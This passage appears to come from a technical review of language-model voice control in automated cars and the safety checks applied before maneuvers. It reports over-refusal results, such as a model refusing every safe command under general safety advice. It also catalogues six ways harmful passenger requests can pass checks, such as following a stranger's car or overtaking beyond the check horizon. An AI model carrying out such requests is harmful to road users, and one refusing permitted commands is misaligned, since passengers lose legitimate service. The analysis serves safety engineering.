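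Other traffic would be a risky source, because cars driving past on both sides can wrongly suggest that the way is clear. An incident in Austin in January 2026 illustrates the risk. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transportation safety board, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Three cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed before the answer came. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo, which had been right to stop, drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

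One remote worker's wrong answer shows that a false claim can release a safeguard on a public road, even in daylight and clear weather, and even when the claim comes from someone whose job is to answer such questions. A single case doesn't establish how often remote workers are wrong.

More detailed tools might reduce such errors. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a method in which a remote operator sees the car's list of objects in a 3D view overlaid with video, draws a polygon around the doubtful object, and marks the area as free space or as an obstacle. This is the same kind of command as "The light is green", but the person giving it can compare the car's data with the video. According to *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024), well-founded corrections require access to raw sensor data, and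 the method could extend to any part of the car's model of its surroundings.

*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) tested a related method in simulation. A car wrongly detected a smoking manhole cover as an obstacle and stopped. A remote operator could step in only after the car had been stopped for 25 seconds, and could then change the limit that the false obstacle had placed on its path. The car then sent the operator a proposed path through the supposed obstacle. It was driving by itself again 72 seconds after it had stopped.

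That is a long time at a green light, and the wait grows when many cars need help at once, as in the San Francisco backlog. A passenger's claim could still be a reason to call the operator sooner. In the example with invented numbers, this would mean about 550 calls for every 100,000 red lights, 50 of them about a light that the car had misread.

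## Which harmful requests pass every check?

A harmful request can get through even when the language model translates it correctly, the command belongs to the grammar, and the pre-execution check works as its engineers intended. This can happen for at least six reasons.

| Why the request passes | Example | Evidence for the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The driving is lawful, but its purpose is harmful. | "Stay behind that grey car." | Argument only |
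| No rule covers the danger. | "Stop here," on a railway crossing | Argument, plus one indirect test |
| The harm comes after the last second checked. | "Overtake now," with a car coming the other way | A mathematical proof |
| Two settings are safe separately but not together. | A short following gap, then a higher speed | Arithmetic |
| The car's picture of the road is wrong. | "Move left," beside a motorcycle that the sensors missed | No test with passenger requests |
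| The traffic changes after the check. | "Move left," with a fast car approaching from behind | Simulation with delayed answers |

### Lawful driving for a harmful purpose

Suppose a passenger wants to find out where a stranger lives and says, "Stay behind that grey car." The ego vehicle keeps its distance, obeys every sign and stops when the grey car stops. The command passes because the check's predicates cover only positions, speeds, lanes and signals, which could be the same if a family were following friends to a restaurant. Adding traffic rules or improving prediction would not distinguish the two trips.

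Screening the wording doesn't help much, because the passenger doesn't need to mention the purpose. Qu and colleagues screen for explicit requests to do harm or break the law, and "Stay behind that grey car" doesn't explicitly ask for either.

Checking who is speaking helps in other cases. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can decide which voice commands a car should carry out. The models were told whether the speaker was the driver, a passenger, a child or unknown, and whether the car had confirmed the speaker's identity. This information could help stop a child from unlocking the doors, but it is less useful against a stalker, who may well own the car.

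The best remedy is probably to leave "follow this vehicle" out of the grammar. The passenger could still name each turn, as in a taxi, but would have to keep the grey car in sight and speak at every junction. The family would have to do the same. Developers seem to favor including the command, since *Language2Drive* lists following another road user among the ordinary instructions a driving model should be able to carry out. A record of past commands could help the police afterward but would reduce every passenger's privacy. Nobody appears to have tested either measure.

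### A rule that isn't in the set

A passenger who wants to get out says "Stop here" while the car is driving over a railway crossing. No road user will reach that spot in the next few seconds, the car can brake gently, and it is below the speed limit. The collision test and the three traffic rules that Lin and colleagues used would all allow the stop. The formulas for German intersections wouldn't prevent it either, because they exclude rail crossings.

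A rule can also be in the set but too loose. A passenger who wants to annoy the driver behind could ask for 80 km/h where 130 km/h is possible, and the car would comply because the formula against impeding traffic allows it.

Lin and colleagues indirectly tested the effect of missing rules by simulating highway driving with and without their three rules. The table shows the number of steps, out of 30 per run, in which the car kept a safe distance, using set-based prediction.

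| Traffic | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Four lanes, moderate | 28.4 | 25.0 |
| Four lanes, dense | 27.7 | 21.4 |
| Five lanes, dense | 27.6 | 19.6 |

On the five-lane road, the car was too close in about 10 steps without the rules and in 2 or 3 steps with them. It didn't crash in either version. Engineers who only count crashes could therefore overlook a missing rule, even one as basic as keeping a safe distance.

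The obvious remedy is to write more rules, but covering a whole traffic code will take years. Until then, engineers could list the kinds of road that the rules cover and have the car refuse passengers' maneuvers everywhere else. If the map shows a rail crossing and the rules don't cover rail crossings, the car would drive across without taking requests. A gap in the rules would then cause a refusal instead of an accident, as long as the map shows the feature and somebody thought to list it. The case for this default rests on an analogy with Autoware.Flex, which ignores any command that its table of conditions doesn't mention. Nobody has published a test of this default for types of road.

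### Harm after the last second checked

A check that looks a few seconds ahead accepts maneuvers that end badly later. The horizon is the number of time steps multiplied by their length, and Lin and colleagues used quite different values in different tests:

| Test | Steps | Length of a step | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway simulation, most-likely prediction | 15 | 0.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Highway simulation, set-based prediction | 8 | 0.2 s | 1.6 s |
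| "Drive faster" at the traffic light | 25 | 0.1 s | 2.5 s |
| 800 recorded city scenarios | 25 | 0.04 s | 1.0 s |

The last row weakens a result from the section on reachability analysis. In 99.8 percent of the recorded scenarios, at least one of the model's three suggestions passed, but passing meant only that the car could avoid a collision for one second.

A passenger behind a truck on a country road says, "Overtake now." The ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and an oncoming car 250 m ahead is travelling at the same speed, so they will meet in five seconds. A check that looks three seconds ahead finds no collision, because the two cars are still 100 m apart at that point. Passing a truck usually takes longer than five seconds, so the ego vehicle will probably still be in the oncoming lane when they meet.

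The best remedy is the verified fallback from the section on reachability analysis. Here the fallback has to bring the ego vehicle back behind the truck, because stopping in the oncoming lane isn't safe. The vehicle must use it while there is still room. The evidence for this method comes from its proof and not from the highway simulation, which had no verified fallback.

The cars trapped near the end of a ramp in Qu and colleagues' merge simulation are an example of this problem. Such cases cluster in a few starting situations, and three of the 50 in that simulation accounted for nine of the 12 collisions. The collision rate was 0.7 percent in the first 30 situations and 2.4 percent in all 50, so a test limited to the first 30 would have made the system look about three times as safe.

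### Settings that are safe only separately

In town, a passenger says, "Keep closer to the car in front," and the model sets the time gap to 1 second. Half an hour later, on the highway, the passenger asks for 108 km/h. Both commands are in the grammar, and both numbers are within bounds.

With the illustrative braking and reaction values from the section on traffic rules, the safe distance for two cars at the same speed v simplifies to

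safe distance = v²/30 + 0.4·v

At v metres per second, a 1-second gap is v metres long, so it grows in proportion to speed, while part of the safe distance grows with the square of speed.

| Speed of both cars | Length of a 1 s gap | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 15 m | 13.5 m |
| 18 m/s (65 km/h) | 18 m | 18 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 30 m | 42 m |

The setting was fine when the passenger chose it but became dangerous when the car passed 65 km/h. At 108 km/h, the gap is 12 m too short. The passenger may mean no harm and may have forgotten the first request.

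A third setting can make this worse. If the passenger also asks for gentler braking, and the software caps all braking at 3 m/s², the safe distance at 15 m/s rises from 13.5 to 32.3 m. The 1-second gap is then too short even in town. Engineers can avoid this by applying the cap only to ordinary braking, not emergency braking.

Separate bounds can exclude every bad combination only if each bound assumes the worst value of the other setting. If the top speed is 130 km/h, the minimum gap would have to be 1.6 seconds. The car would then reject a 1-second gap at 50 km/h, where 0.9 seconds is enough.

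It is better to calculate the minimum gap continuously from the current speed and let the passenger only lengthen it. A safe-distance rule in the pre-execution check has much the same effect, because it tests the planned movement regardless of the settings that produced it. Seegert and colleagues don't mention testing settings together in their interface. μDrive's protection against conflicting rules wouldn't catch an unsafe combination of speed and gap either, because it only compares rules that change the same setting.

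No published driving test of these systems seems to combine two such settings. The simulated drive by Seegert and colleagues included one configuration command, a speed limit of 30 km/h. Arithmetic is enough to justify a joint check here. A test would mainly show whether engineers had remembered every combination.

### A wrong picture of the road

A passenger asks the car to move into the left lane, where its software has overlooked a motorcycle. The check calculates correctly, but its data omit the motorcycle, so it approves the lane change. A passenger's false claim, discussed in the previous section, has a similar result. Here the error comes from the car's own sensing system, so keeping the passenger's words out of the data doesn't prevent it.

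Errors about the road surface are harder to notice because no object is missing from the perceived scene. At 20 m/s, the illustrative values give a safe distance of 21.3 m on a dry road. If rain halves both cars' braking power, the safe distance rises to 34.7 m, so a check that still assumes a dry road accepts a gap about 13 m too short.

Cars that take no requests are also vulnerable to perception errors. But each request can add a maneuver the car wouldn't otherwise have made, and a perception error could make that maneuver unsafe.

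The best remedy for missed detections is a second sensor of a different type, combined with larger margins and lower speeds when the sensors disagree or the weather is bad. Some set-based predictions place imaginary vehicles in hidden areas, which accounts for road users behind a corner or a parked van, but not for a motorcyclist in plain view whom the software failed to detect.

We don't know how well any of this works for passengers' requests. Qu and colleagues' system read exact positions from the simulator, and Afroze and colleagues assumed that the speech recognition, the speaker's identity and the state of the vehicle were all correct. These are sensible ways to study one component at a time, but the resulting error rates leave out failures caused by errors in these inputs.

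### Approval that is out of date

The system by Seegert and colleagues needs 1.7 seconds for a translation, and a car at 30 m/s covers 51 m in that time. If a passenger says "Take this exit" 60 m before the exit lane ends, the car has 9 m left when the command arrives. If the command took 5.56 seconds, the time GPT-4o needed in SanDRA, the car would be more than 100 m past the exit.

For moving traffic, the difference in speed matters more than the distance covered. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, and a car in the left lane is 35 m behind and travelling at 40 m/s. When the passenger asks to move left, a collision would be 3.5 seconds away, which meets the two-second condition in the lane-change script that Liu and colleagues published. By the time the translation is ready, the other car is 18 m behind and a collision would be 1.8 seconds away. A check on the old data therefore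 accepts a lane change that a check on the new data would refuse.

The same can happen with commands that don't involve steering. Afroze and colleagues point out that unlocking the doors may be fine in a parked car but should be refused at highway speed. If the software approves the command while the car is parked but carries it out after the car has set off, the result is dangerous even though the approval was correct.

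The remedy is to run the check on fresh data just before the maneuver, repeat it during the maneuver, and let every approval expire after a fraction of a second. The car also needs a fallback if a check fails partway through, because a car that is halfway into the next lane can turn back only if its old lane is still free.

This remedy has the best evidence of the six. Liu and colleagues' system keeps testing its conditions while the car drives, and in their delay test slower answers caused hardly any additional collisions. The score for keeping a sufficient time to collision ranged from 0.88 to 0.92, close to the 0.91 in the main experiment. However, all the requests were ordinary.

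Other simulations hide the problem. The one by Qu and colleagues pauses traffic until the software has decided. In Lin and colleagues' simulation, the car makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, but the model takes over five seconds to answer, so the simulator must have paused too.

### What the remedies cost

When a maneuver must satisfy every rule to pass, each new rule can only reduce the number that pass. Suppose, hypothetically, that each rule wrongly refuses 1 percent of safe requests, independently of the others. Twenty rules would then refuse 18 percent of them, and fifty would refuse 39 percent. Real rules overlap, so the total should be lower, but three rules were enough to make SanDRA's car use its fallback in about a quarter of the simulated highway steps.

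A longer horizon usually has a similar effect. In the single-lane example from the section on reachability analysis, where the car ahead might brake hard at any moment, keeping a constant speed passes a two-second check but fails a three-second one. Most of the time the car ahead doesn't brake, so most of these refusals are needless.

Yet when Lin and colleagues tried horizons of 10, 25 and 50 steps (0.4, 1 and 2 seconds) on the recorded city traffic, the share of scenarios with an acceptable maneuver did not fall as the horizon grew. They explain that short horizons often left too little time to complete a lane change. At the assumed sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², a car initially driving straight moves 0.3 m sideways in 0.4 seconds, which isn't enough to touch the next lane from the middle of its own. A longer horizon makes "always avoid a collision" harder to satisfy but "eventually reach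 the left lane" easier. The other cars also followed their recorded paths in this test, so a longer horizon didn't enlarge the areas to avoid, whereas with set-based prediction it would.

Afroze and colleagues measured the cost of caution more directly. Their 202 scenarios include 41 commands that the car should carry out and 161 that it should not, because it should refuse, ask a question, leave the action to the driver or respond in some other way. They gave a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, three different sets of instructions:

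| Instructions in the prompt | Wrongly carried out, of 161 | Wrongly refused, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer format only | 3 | 37 |
| The format and general safety advice | 0 | 41 |
| The format and detailed rules | 6 | 17 |

When given general safety advice, the model accepted no dangerous commands because it refused every command, including the safe ones. A false-acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-rejection rate.

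Better models improve both figures. With the detailed rules, GPT-4o wrongly carried out two commands and refused two safe ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly carried out three and refused none. Llama 3.1 8B, an intermediate model, refused only one safe command but wrongly carried out 22. Even two errors in 161 are compatible with a true error rate of over 4 percent. Afroze and colleagues conclude that separate software must check permissions and the state of the vehicle before any command takes effect, but they didn't build or test such software.

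### How few unsafe requests the tests contain

To measure false acceptances, researchers have to test a system with requests it should refuse. Hardly anyone has done this with a system that checks maneuvers before carrying them out.

| System | Requests in the test | Deliberately unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Seegert and colleagues | 200 | No such category |
| Lin and colleagues (SanDRA) | 4 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues (SchedulingDSL) | 1,050 | 0 |
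| Autoware.Flex, driving tests | 9 | 0 |
| Qu and colleagues | 138 | 23, of which 2 while driving |

The most reckless of the four requests in SanDRA was to drive aggressively. Qu and colleagues' refusals came from screening the wording of requests, so we still have no measurement of how often a traffic check accepts a harmful one.

Qu and colleagues also included ten borderline requests, which they say have no correct answer. One was "Stay glued to the bumper of the car ahead so nobody cuts in." Jev refused none of the ten outright and held 30 percent of its answers for clarification. GPT-6-luna, a reasoning model, refused in 37 percent of its answers and held 40 percent. The models differed widely on these requests, although they had agreed on the openly unsafe ones. A traffic check would be most useful for borderline requests, because their danger depends more on conditions on the road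 than on the wording.

The largest related test covers models that turn images and words directly into driving, with no grammar and no separate check. *SafeDriveVLA* reports 150 simulated routes on which a voice gives an instruction at the moment it becomes dangerous. The same words would be harmless elsewhere, so a model can't pass by refusing certain phrases. The best version of an earlier model, SimLingo, had 60 collisions on these routes. The new model, which first predicts whether it should follow, delay or override the instruction, had 38, or about one for every four routes.

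*Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 benchmark, includes malicious instructions and misleading statements about the scene. It scores how a model responds to them, but doesn't test driving when the model's commands must pass a check.

A model that ignores its passengers also ignores dangerous requests, so results like these are easy to misread. In *ICR-Drive* (2026), misleading instructions raised one driving model's score for avoiding infractions by 0.116, to 0.936. The model left its route early and completed only about 30 percent of it, so it had fewer chances to break a rule. *Language2Drive* tests whether a model follows instructions by giving it two opposite ones in the same scene, such as turning left and going straight. In 93.2 percent of the successful drives, the model failed when it received the opposite instruction,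 which suggests that many of the successes were what the model would have done anyway.

A useful test of a pre-execution check would use elements of both designs. It would send each request once when it is safe and once when it isn't, and report how often the car wrongly accepts and how often it wrongly refuses. It would also need far more than 23 requests. Even if the car makes no false acceptances, it takes about 300 independent unsafe requests to show that the true false-acceptance rate is probably below 1 percent.
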